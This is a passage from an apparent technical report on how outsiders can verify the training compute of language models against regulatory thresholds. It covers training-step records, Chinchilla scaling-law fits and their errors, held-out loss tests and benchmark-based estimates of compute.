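Under-reporting, which is what matters for a compute threshold, is harder to catch because the verifier can't test for text that the developer left out of the record. Retraining part of the run would expose the omission, because the result wouldn't match the next checkpoint, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few parts would go undetected. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist in advance.

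*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) addresses the problem of hidden data by recording every training step. The software runs alongside the training program and signs a record of each update, with fingerprints of the batch and of the weights before and after. It then replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the recorded batch produces the recorded change. If every replay of a falsified step exposes it, 100 falsified steps would go undetected 37% of the time, but 500 would go undetected less than 1% of the time. The token count is the sum of the tokens in the recorded batches. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and training the largest took at most 19% longer with it.

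Both methods require the developer to save the right records from the first training step, so a verifier can't use them on a model whose developer kept none. A verifier also sees only the runs that the developer submits. Liu and Sharma's software runs on the developer's own machines, and its guarantees assume that the developer can't forge or extract the part that signs the records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find undeclared runs, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory and inspectors would require a training record that accounts for each snapshot. This would give inspectors evidence that the developer didn't choose, but it would require special firmware, inspections and a register of who owns the chips.

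### A worked range

Suppose a developer released a model's weights in August 2025, and an outsider counted 50 billion active parameters. The developer kept no training records and disclosed only that the model used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. By the 6ND rule, training on each trillion tokens takes 3×10^23 FLOP.

| Assumption about the data | Training tokens (trillion) | Training compute (FLOP) |
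|---|---|---|
| Minimum from the developer's disclosure | 10 | 3.0×10^24 |
| Median of similar models | 16 | 4.8×10^24 |
| Largest of those models | 36 | 1.1×10^25 |
| Epoch AI's figure for gpt-oss-120b | 150 | 4.5×10^25 |
| Usable part of the indexed web, one pass | 51 to 204 | 1.5×10^25 to 6.1×10^25 |
| Usable part of the indexed web, four passes | 204 to 816 | 6.1×10^25 to 2.4×10^26 |

Given the stock of web text and a normal amount of repetition, the model could have used up to about 80 times the minimum compute. Comparison with similar models narrows the estimate to between 10 and 36 trillion training tokens. The model would cross the AI Act's threshold at 33 trillion, and the only similar model trained on more than that is Alibaba's Qwen3, at 36 trillion. The model is therefore probably below the threshold if its developer is typical, but checkers have the most reason to examine developers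 that may not be typical.

A more cautious range of 10 to 150 trillion tokens, which allows for a figure like gpt-oss-120b's, gives 3.0×10^24 to 4.5×10^25 FLOP. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.2×10^25, just above the threshold. The true value could be almost 4× higher or lower.

The estimate also depends on the release date. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues estimate 2.4-fold. If the same model had come out a year later, the median would rise from 16 trillion tokens to 38–59 trillion. The corresponding compute would be 1.2×10^25 to 1.8×10^25 FLOP, which would put even a typical model above the threshold.

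For a closed model, an outsider also has to estimate the number of active parameters. If that estimate is accurate only to within 3×, and its error is independent of the error in the token estimate, the cautious range for tokens gives a compute estimate that could be nearly 6× too high or too low.

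## Testing claimed parameters and tokens against held-out loss

A model's loss on new text falls as its parameters and training tokens increase. An outsider with a formula linking the three can calculate the loss expected from the developer's claimed parameter and token counts, then compare it with the measured loss. If the weights are public, the outsider can instead count the parameters and solve the formula for the number of tokens. But extra tokens hardly lower the loss of a model already trained on trillions of them, so a small error in the formula becomes a very large error in the estimated token count.

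### The scaling law and its constants

Researchers usually report loss in nats per token. At each position in a test text, they take the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a loss of 1.81 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 16%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the losses to the formula

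L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word of a text is not always predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. People often call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters that was trained with the same compute.

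Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the constants in a paper titled *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original losses weren't public, so the team recovered 245 of the runs from a chart, estimating each loss to within about 0.01 from the colour of its point. They dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
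|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The unrounded figures come from comments in the 2022 paper's source file. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the token penalty about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. A larger fault in the original fit was that the software averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them and stopped before finding the best constants, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. This also made the confidence intervals so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

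Both sets of constants are out of date because developers no longer train models the way the 2022 team did, but they still show how a fit behaves outside its data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, well inside the range of the runs, the unrounded constants predict a loss of 2.355 and the refit predicts 2.372. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 25 times as many parameters and 31 times as many tokens as the largest runs, the unrounded constants predict 1.812 and the refit predicts 1.893, so the gap grows from 0.017 to 0.081 nat.

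*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the 2022 advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens still holds after such corrections. But checking a claimed parameter and token count requires the predicted loss, which is much less stable under the same corrections.

### Comparing models that split text differently

Losses per token aren't comparable across tokenizers, because a longer token is harder to predict. The usual remedy is to divide the loss by the length of the text instead:

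bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts nats to bits. English characters nearly always take one byte, so Llama 3's tokenizer averages about 3.94 bytes per token and Llama 2's about 3.17. A loss of 1.81 nats per token is 0.66 bits per byte with Llama 3's tokenizer and 0.82 with Llama 2's.

The 2022 runs used a tokenizer with 32,000 entries, a quarter as many as Llama 3's. If it splits English roughly as Llama 2's does, a model that exactly matches a predicted loss of 1.81 nats per token would have a loss of 2.25 nats per token when measured with Llama 3's tokenizer. A checker who did not convert between the tokenizers would see a gap of 0.44 nats, six times the token penalty that the 2022 constants give for Llama 3.1 405B.

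The claimed token count needs the same conversion, but this matters far less. Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens equal about 19.4 trillion of the older, shorter tokens, and using the larger count lowers the predicted loss by only 0.004 nat.

### Working back to the number of tokens

Once the outsider has counted the parameters and measured the loss, they can rearrange the formula to give the tokens:

D = (B ÷ (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

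The bracket contains B divided by the loss left after subtracting the floor and the parameter penalty. For a large model, this remainder is a small difference between two much larger numbers. The exponent 1/β, which is 3.5 with the unrounded 2022 constants, magnifies any error in it.

The table applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B and its 15.6 trillion training tokens. It assumes that the measured loss equals the predicted loss, and shows which token counts would remain possible if the prediction could be wrong by 0.05 nat. Losses are in nats.

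| | 2022 constants, as printed | 2022 constants, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Parameter penalty | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Token penalty | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Predicted loss | 1.819 | 1.812 | 1.893 |
| Rise in loss with half the tokens | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Fall in loss with ten times the tokens | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Token counts within a 0.05-nat error | 0.19× to 27× | 0.16× to 67× | 0.07× to no limit |

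Halving the tokens raises the loss by less than 0.02 nat whichever constants the checker uses. With the unrounded 2022 constants, an error of 0.05 nat allows anything from 2.4 trillion to about 1,050 trillion tokens, or 5.9×10^24 to 2.5×10^27 FLOP. That range starts below the AI Act's threshold. Four passes over the usable indexed web would provide only 816 trillion tokens, so the stock of text gives a tighter upper limit than the loss does.

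With the refitted constants, the held-out loss sets no upper limit on training tokens. The whole token penalty is 0.031 nat, so even unlimited tokens couldn't lower the loss by 0.05 nat. The standard error on E alone, 0.03, is about as large as this penalty.

Using the wrong set of constants causes similar errors. If the true loss were the refit's 1.893 and a checker used the unrounded 2022 constants, the formula would give 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. If the true loss were 1.812 and the checker used the refit, no token count would fit, because 1.812 is below the refit's floor of 1.817.

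An error of 0.05 nat is fairly optimistic. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, refitted the Chinchilla formula to the roughly 90% of the 2022 runs that used the least compute, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions were off by about 2.3%, or 0.04 nat at Llama's loss, even though all the runs came from one team using one recipe.

The test works better on smaller training runs, where the token penalty is larger. This table again shows the token counts that remain possible with an error of 0.05 nat:

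| Claimed tokens | 2022 constants, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.58× to 1.9× | 0.54× to 2.2× |
| 1 trillion | 0.38× to 3.9× | 0.28× to 11× |
| 15.6 trillion | 0.16× to 67× | 0.07× to no limit |

At 100 billion tokens, the check is accurate to within about 2×, which would make it one of the better checks available to an outsider, but frontier developers passed that scale years ago. The figures also assume that the checker knows the exact parameter count. If the true count were a third of the estimate for a model of Llama's size, the loss would be 0.021 nat higher than predicted, a larger increase than halving the tokens would cause.

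### What the constants depend on

The floor, E, depends on the test text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 117 models trained on program code and got an E of 0.22, compared with 1.69 to 1.82 for the 2022 runs. Code is far more predictable than prose. With the constants for code, the formula predicts a loss of 0.23 for a model of Llama's size and token count. If losses average in proportion to the mix of text, adding one percentage point of code to a test set of prose would lower the expected loss by about 0.016 nat. Doubling Llama's training tokens would lower it by slightly less, about 0.013 nat with the unrounded 2022 constants. A different formula, Farseer, fitted the same 117 models slightly better (an average error of 0.82% compared with 1.03%) and has a floor of zero. The floor therefore also depends on which formula the researcher picks, and no run can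 measure it directly.

The constants also depend on the training data. A developer who filters out poor text can reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so a checker using someone else's constants would overestimate the amount of training. This matters for Llama, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes Llama 3's improvement over earlier versions mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale.

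For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear whether N should be the number of active parameters or the total. With the unrounded 2022 constants, DeepSeek-V3's parameter penalty is 0.106 nat for its active parameters and 0.040 for its total. The difference of 0.066 is almost as large as the model's token penalty of 0.073. Researchers have proposed formulas for these models that include the number of experts, but a checker would again need constants from comparable models.

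In *(Mis)Fitting*, Margaret Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they had fitted the curve. The researchers also trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters to see how ordinary choices alter the result. The best learning rate was four times higher for their smallest models than for their largest, and using one rate for every size changed the fitted law dramatically. Leaving out the largest models also changed it.

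The definition of a parameter also matters. When Li and colleagues fitted another team's data, leaving embeddings out of N gave a substantially different scaling law, and the difference grew with scale. Embeddings are only 0.5% of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters, but they can be a large share of the tiny models used for fitting. The researchers saw no visible change when they used the 6ND rule instead of a fuller operation count.

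*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that the same kind of detail helps explain why an influential 2020 study recommended far fewer tokens for large models than Hoffmann's team did in 2022. One cause was the warmup, the early part of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. The 2020 study's warmup was too long for small models, so they appeared to need more tokens at low compute. Scaling the warmup with model size, and tuning the learning rate, batch size and one other optimiser setting for each size, produced results close to those of Hoffmann's team.

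Repeated data breaks the formula in another way, because D can't stand both for distinct tokens and for tokens processed. Bryant and Liu separate the two, using D for distinct tokens and T for the total with repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h ÷ (1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. It equals the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10.37 for 32,000 tokens. The last term in h grows when a model is large relative to its distinct data. This accounts for overfitting, where the model learns peculiarities of its training text and predicts new text less well. When no data are repeated and data are plentiful, the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's.

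A checker who ignored repetition in the training data would err in the developer's favour. The model in the European Commission's example trained on the same text 164 times, so it would have a higher loss than a model trained on 10 trillion different tokens. The Chinchilla formula would therefore give too few tokens and too little compute.

### Errors when the law reaches beyond its data

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the link between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that scaling laws are observed patterns that may not hold beyond current experience. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far researchers can safely extrapolate these laws. Only 13 of the 51 papers they reviewed trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

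Bryant and Liu tested their formula on five published sets of language-model runs. In each set, they fitted it to the runs that used less compute and predicted the loss of roughly the tenth that used the most. The table gives the typical error as a share of the loss, with the equivalent in nats at Llama's predicted loss of 1.81.

| Runs | Chinchilla formula | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|
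| The 2022 runs | 2.3% (0.04) | 0.8% (0.01) |
| Largest open set from a single recipe | 2.2% (0.04) | 0.5% (0.01) |
| Up to about 640 tokens per parameter | 3.7% (0.07) | 1.4% (0.03) |
| Repeated data | 9.3% (0.17) | 6.0% (0.11) |
| Re-run with a learning-rate schedule like the 2020 study's | 9.8% (0.18) | 6.3% (0.11) |

Their formula does better on every set. In the last two rows, though, its error is still larger than Llama's whole token penalty.

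*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible formula with smooth bends between straight stretches. On the 2022 runs, it predicted held-out losses to within 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula. On models trained with a constant learning rate, the errors were 0.8% and 7.2% respectively. An error of 0.4% is about 0.007 nat at Llama's loss, small enough to detect a halving of the tokens under the 2022 constants. But that accuracy is for models trained with the same recipe as those in the fit and not much larger. The paper also shows that the formula can predict a bend in the curve only if some of the fitted runs come close to it.

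*Skaling* (2026), which presents another variant, shows that the choice of runs to fit matters as much as the formula. The variant and the Chinchilla formula did about equally well on the most distant held-out runs when both were fitted to a full grid of model sizes and token counts. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error quadrupled, while the variant's fell slightly.

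Longer extrapolations are harder. Delphi is a set of 88 training runs from the Marin Community that share one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted several methods to the 81 smaller runs, which used up to 3×10^20 FLOP, and predicted the loss of the seven larger ones, which used up to 10^23 FLOP, or 333 times as much. A plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149 nat on average, about twice Llama's token penalty under the 2022 constants. The Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by 0.018 nat. The best method, which used a machine-learning model to correct the Chinchilla fit, missed by 0.009 nat on average but by 0.032 nat on the largest run.

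Different curves can also fit the same runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of runs, including the 2022 runs, Llama 3's and Delphi's. They then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as closely and compared the curves at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between curves by 14× to 146×, depending on the set. Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. On synthetic data, however, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by 75×.

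Software by Mlodozeniec and Frei can measure this ambiguity. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any constants in each box could achieve, and discards boxes where that error is too high compared with the best fit so far. It can then bound the losses that all the near-best fits predict for a larger model. A checker could use those bounds to report every token count consistent with the runs, instead of only the one that a single curve gives.

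### Obstacles to measuring the loss

To calculate the loss, an outsider needs the probability the model gave to the actual next token at every position in the test text. Anyone with the weights can compute these probabilities. Most commercial APIs return at most the probability of the token the model generated, which is often a different one. Repeated sampling doesn't solve this, because low-probability tokens contribute most to the loss. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2 nats to the total, and an outsider would need tens of thousands of samples at that one position to estimate that probability. Outsiders can therefore rarely run the test on closed models without the developer's help.

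Post-training makes held-out loss harder to interpret, even when the weights are public. It can worsen a model's predictions of ordinary web text by an amount that varies between developers, making the model look as if it had trained on fewer tokens than it did. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that bits per byte follow compute much less closely for families of post-trained models than for the Delphi runs.

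The result also depends on how loss is measured. The same paper repeated the Delphi team's measurements of bits per byte on solutions to school mathematics problems, using ten of the same models but a different selection of problems and slightly different prompts. Its figures differed from the originals by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at most. At Llama's loss, 0.84% is 0.015 nat, about the effect of halving the training tokens.

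The test text must also be new to the model. If the model has memorised 1% of the text and predicts that part almost perfectly, the loss falls by about 0.018 nats, and the outsider will overestimate the number of training tokens. Using text written after the model's release removes most of this problem, though new pages may quote older text. New text also contains new names and events, which raise the loss a little. The amount of text matters less. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, averaging over a million independent tokens reduces the random error to 0.003 nats.

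### A ladder of smaller models from the same developer

Many of these problems shrink if the constants come from a series of the developer's own smaller models, called a ladder. These models share the large model's data, tokenizer, architecture and optimiser settings, and the checker can measure every model on the same text. Any unusual feature of the text then affects both the prediction and the measurement. The checker also needs the large model's base checkpoint, saved before post-training.

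A ladder predicted loss accurately in particle physics. For *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of particle collisions trained with up to 3×10^18 FLOP. They then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. Language models may scale less regularly, as the Delphi results show.

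If a ladder reduced the error to the Delphi team's 0.018 nat, the range for Llama 3.1 405B would shrink from 0.16–67× to about 0.46–2.8× with the unrounded 2022 constants. With the refitted ones, it would still be 0.29–11×. To keep the extrapolation within Delphi's 333×, the ladder's largest model would need about 1.1×10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of Llama's compute. Meta's ladder for Llama 3 reached 10^22 FLOP, which would require a 3,800× extrapolation.

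Copies of the large model saved partway through training are a poor substitute for a ladder. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the learning rate hasn't yet come down at that stage, so a copy has a higher loss than a model whose training was scheduled to end there.

A dishonest developer can defeat a ladder by misreporting every rung. Suppose the true token count is k times the reported count, D′, for the large model and all the small ones. The formula becomes

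L = E + A/N^α + (B ÷ k^β)/D′^β

If a developer understates the training tokens of every model by the same factor, the scaling law keeps its form with a smaller B, the coefficient on the token term. A curve fitted to the ladder of small models absorbs the false counts, and the large model's loss falls exactly where the curve predicts. The checker therefore needs independent evidence of the tokens used to train the small models. A regulator could train the ladder itself using the developer's code and data, or require signed records of each training step.

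### Mismatches that loss can expose

If a developer trains a model identical to Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens but claims fewer, the model's loss will be lower than expected for the claimed token count. The table gives this gap in nats.

| Claimed tokens | Claimed compute (FLOP) | Gap, 2022 constants (unrounded) | Gap, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 trillion | 1.9×10^25 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
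| 4 trillion | 9.7×10^24 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| 1 trillion | 2.4×10^24 | 0.085 | 0.054 |
| 100 billion | 2.4×10^23 | 0.230 | 0.166 |

With a prediction error of 0.05 nat, a checker would notice a false claim of 1 trillion tokens, but only barely if the refit is right. A claim of 100 billion would be obviously false. But a developer trying to avoid the AI Act's threshold would have no reason to claim so few, since claiming 4 trillion tokens already puts the model below 10^25 FLOP. Detecting that claim would require a prediction accurate to within 0.02 to 0.03 nat, and the best method in the Delphi comparison was off by 0.032 nat for the largest model.

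The loss can also reveal that a model once had more parameters. With either set of constants, a 16-billion-parameter model has a loss about 0.037 nat lower than an 8-billion-parameter one trained on the same tokens. If a developer pruned half of the larger model's parameters and it kept most of its ability, the pruned model's loss would be too low for its size. A checker with a good ladder might notice this, but couldn't detect the pruning from the shapes of the remaining weights. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, halving the parameters changes the loss by only 0.012 nat, so a checker would not notice the pruning.

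An honest developer can also produce a loss well below the prediction by using cleaner data or a better optimiser, and training methods improve every year. A checker could then ask the developer to train one or two small models with the claimed recipe. If these also beat their predicted losses by a similar margin, the recipe probably explains the gap. If they don't, the developer has to explain where the large model's advantage came from.

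## Estimating training compute from benchmark scores

Outsiders can rarely measure a closed model's loss, but anyone with access to the model can test it on benchmarks. The scores can be used to estimate the model's capability-equivalent compute. This can be several times higher or lower than the compute the developer used, because models trained with the same compute often score very differently.

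### Epoch AI's procedure

To make such an estimate, Epoch AI collects scores on benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU, a set of about 16,000 questions on academic subjects, both for models whose compute it knows and for the models it wants to estimate. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to the models of known compute. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))

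where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, x₀ is the value of x at which the score reaches 50%, and a sets the steepness. Solving for x gives

x = x₀ + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ a

The checker enters the unknown model's benchmark score and gets an estimate of its training compute. Each benchmark gives a separate estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median, so one odd result has little effect. When possible, it also compares the median with what it knows about the developer's chips.

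To measure the error in its estimates, Epoch AI left out models whose training compute is known, refitted the curves to the rest and estimated the compute of the models it had left out. It left out the Llama 3 models both one at a time and all together.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1× too high |
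| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5× too low |
| Whole family: 8B | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 2.1× too low |
| Whole family: 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2× too high |
| Whole family: 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2× too high |

The estimates were within 2.2× of the true values on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1× to 5.0×. That is impressive for a method that only needs to query the model. But five of these models used less than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The method put two of them, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, above it, so a regulator relying on these estimates would have wrongly suspected their developers of underreporting.

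The test also covers only a few models, all from developers who publish their training details, so it can't show whether closed models follow the same curves.

### Evidence that scores follow compute

Epoch AI took its S-shaped curves from an earlier study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which covered 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, rose fairly smoothly with compute. When the researchers fitted curves to only the weaker models and used them to predict the stronger models' scores, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average across a tenfold increase in compute. The errors were larger for bigger increases.

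Single tasks were harder to predict than whole benchmarks. More than half of the tasks could be predicted to within 10%, but some had much larger errors because scores jumped suddenly. Curves fitted only to low-scoring models also predicted poorly, since there was little data on where the steep part of the curve begins.

The study used "scaled compute", the least compute that could reach the model's loss with an optimal split between parameters and tokens. Developers must report the compute they actually used, which is often higher because many deliberately train small models on far more tokens than is optimal to make them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B used 7.2×10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, but its scaled compute is only about 2.9×10^23 with the unrounded 2022 scaling-law constants. A checker who treats scaled compute read off a curve as actual compute would therefore underestimate this model's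 training compute by a factor of about 2.5, an error that favours a developer who under-reports.

In a later analysis using ordinary training compute, Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Below that level, most models do little better than the 25% expected from random guessing, and some do worse because they don't follow the answer format. A score near 25% therefore suggests that training compute was low but gives almost no information about how low. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a competition mathematics benchmark, scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but with much more scatter.

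MATH Level 5 scores vary widely among models trained with similar compute. Epoch AI lists about 7.8×10^24 FLOP for three models that scored 22% (Llama 3 70B), 39% (Llama 3.1 70B, released three months later) and 58% (Qwen2.5 72B). At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap between the lowest and highest scores would correspond to a 130-fold difference. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 46% with 1.8×10^24 FLOP, slightly higher than Llama 3.1 405B, which used 21 times as much compute.

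### Release date as a rival predictor

Scores also rise with time, because developers use more compute each year and find better ways to train. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared how well release date and scaled compute predict scores on six benchmarks. They fitted curves to the older of 38 models and predicted the scores of the newer ones.

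Some of their forecasts predicted the benchmark score directly from date or compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Another was PC-1, a weighted average of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

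| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecasts overall, but compute did slightly better at direct prediction. When the researchers tested direct prediction on all the models instead of only the frontier, compute did clearly better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. This makes sense, since a developer may release a small model and a large one on the same day, and only compute distinguishes them. The frontier results come from very few models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the differences in the table could be partly chance.

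Even the smaller of these errors is large when converted to compute. If scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, as on GPQA Diamond, an error of 10 points corresponds to a factor of about 7 in compute. The success of release date as a predictor also suggests that a typical score for a frontier model mostly indicates that the model is typical of the frontier at its release. To estimate compute from the score, a checker has to compare it with the scores of models of similar age.

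### Inverting one curve by hand

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests. In the steep middle of the curve a straight line is a good approximation, so a checker can start from one reference model and move along a line with the slope of 12 points per tenfold increase:

compute = reference compute × 10^((score − reference score) ÷ 12)

Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 3.8×10^25 FLOP. GPT-4o is two points lower, which gives 3.8×10^25 × 10^(−2/12), or 2.6×10^25 FLOP.

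Random error in the scores makes this figure much less precise than it looks. Each point corresponds to a factor of 1.21 in compute, so a three-point error changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8 and a five-point error by a factor of 2.6. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for GPT-4o's score and 3.1 points for Llama's. If these describe the error in each score, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Its 95% interval is then nearly 8 points either way, or a factor of about 4.5 in compute. Fitting a curve to many reference models averages out their errors, but not the error in GPT-4o's score.

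The choice of reference model matters far more. The table repeats the calculation for GPT-4o with other models from the same tests.

| Reference model | Score | Compute (FLOP) | Resulting estimate for GPT-4o (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 33% | 2.1×10^25 | 4.5×10^26 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 42% | 1.8×10^25 | 6.9×10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51% | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 7.9×10^24 | 1.7×10^25 |
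| DeepSeek-V2 | 42% | 1.0×10^24 | 3.8×10^24 |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 120, and the lowest is below the AI Act's threshold. Epoch AI uses only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which excludes GPT-4 because it was trained when methods were less efficient. This rule is sensible, but it relies on a guess that closed models such as GPT-4o were also at least as efficient as Llama 3, which a checker can't confirm without knowing their training compute. If the closed model was less efficient than the reference models, the estimate will be too low.

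The compute of the reference models is sometimes uncertain too. For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI gets 6.3×10^24 FLOP from the parameters and tokens but 9.8×10^24 from the chip hours. It uses the geometric mean, 7.9×10^24, in its GPQA analysis and 6.3×10^24 in the leave-one-out test.

### Saturation, leaked questions and test conditions

A straight line doesn't fit near the top of the S-curve, where models already answer nearly every question correctly. The table shows how much the compute estimate grows when a model scores two points higher, assuming a curve that rises 17 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest. MATH Level 5 scores rise by that much on average.

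| Score | Score with two more points | Increase in estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 1.3× |
| 80% | 82% | 1.6× |
| 90% | 92% | 2.3× |
| 95% | 97% | 6× |

Many benchmarks also contain faulty questions, so the best possible score may be below 100%. A checker who assumes a ceiling of 100% will underestimate the training compute of a model at the real ceiling. Newer, harder benchmarks avoid saturation, but few reference models with known compute have scores on them, and older reference models often score close to zero.

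Test questions can also leak into training data. A model that has memorised the answers will score higher than its general ability warrants, so the checker will overestimate its compute. If a model would have scored 50% and has memorised a random tenth of the questions, its score rises to 55%. On GPQA Diamond, this would make its compute look 2.6× as large. Developers can cause a similar error without any leak by training for the skills that a benchmark tests, and Epoch AI warns that models can do very well on specific benchmarks without being better in general. Taking the median across benchmarks helps if only a few of them are affected. Writing new questions works better, but the checker must then run all the reference models on them.

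Leaked benchmark questions and narrow training raise the compute estimate, so they are more likely to make an honest developer look suspicious than to hide compute. To hide compute, a developer would have to lower the model's scores, for example by training it to get some questions wrong. That would be hard to reconcile with selling the model as a capable product.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, Pimpale and colleagues measured about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools. The best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. A checker who compared one developer's best result with another's result from a basic setup could mistake better tools for more training compute.

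### Joining many benchmarks in one index

Because benchmarks saturate quickly, an old model and a new one often have no useful benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

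score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. If a newer model and an older one never took the same test, models that took both kinds of test link them.

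The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for known errors in the questions. On a four-choice benchmark, where random guessing earns 25%, GPT-4o's score of 49% becomes 32%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the lower three tiers had errors, so a score of 57% counts as full marks.

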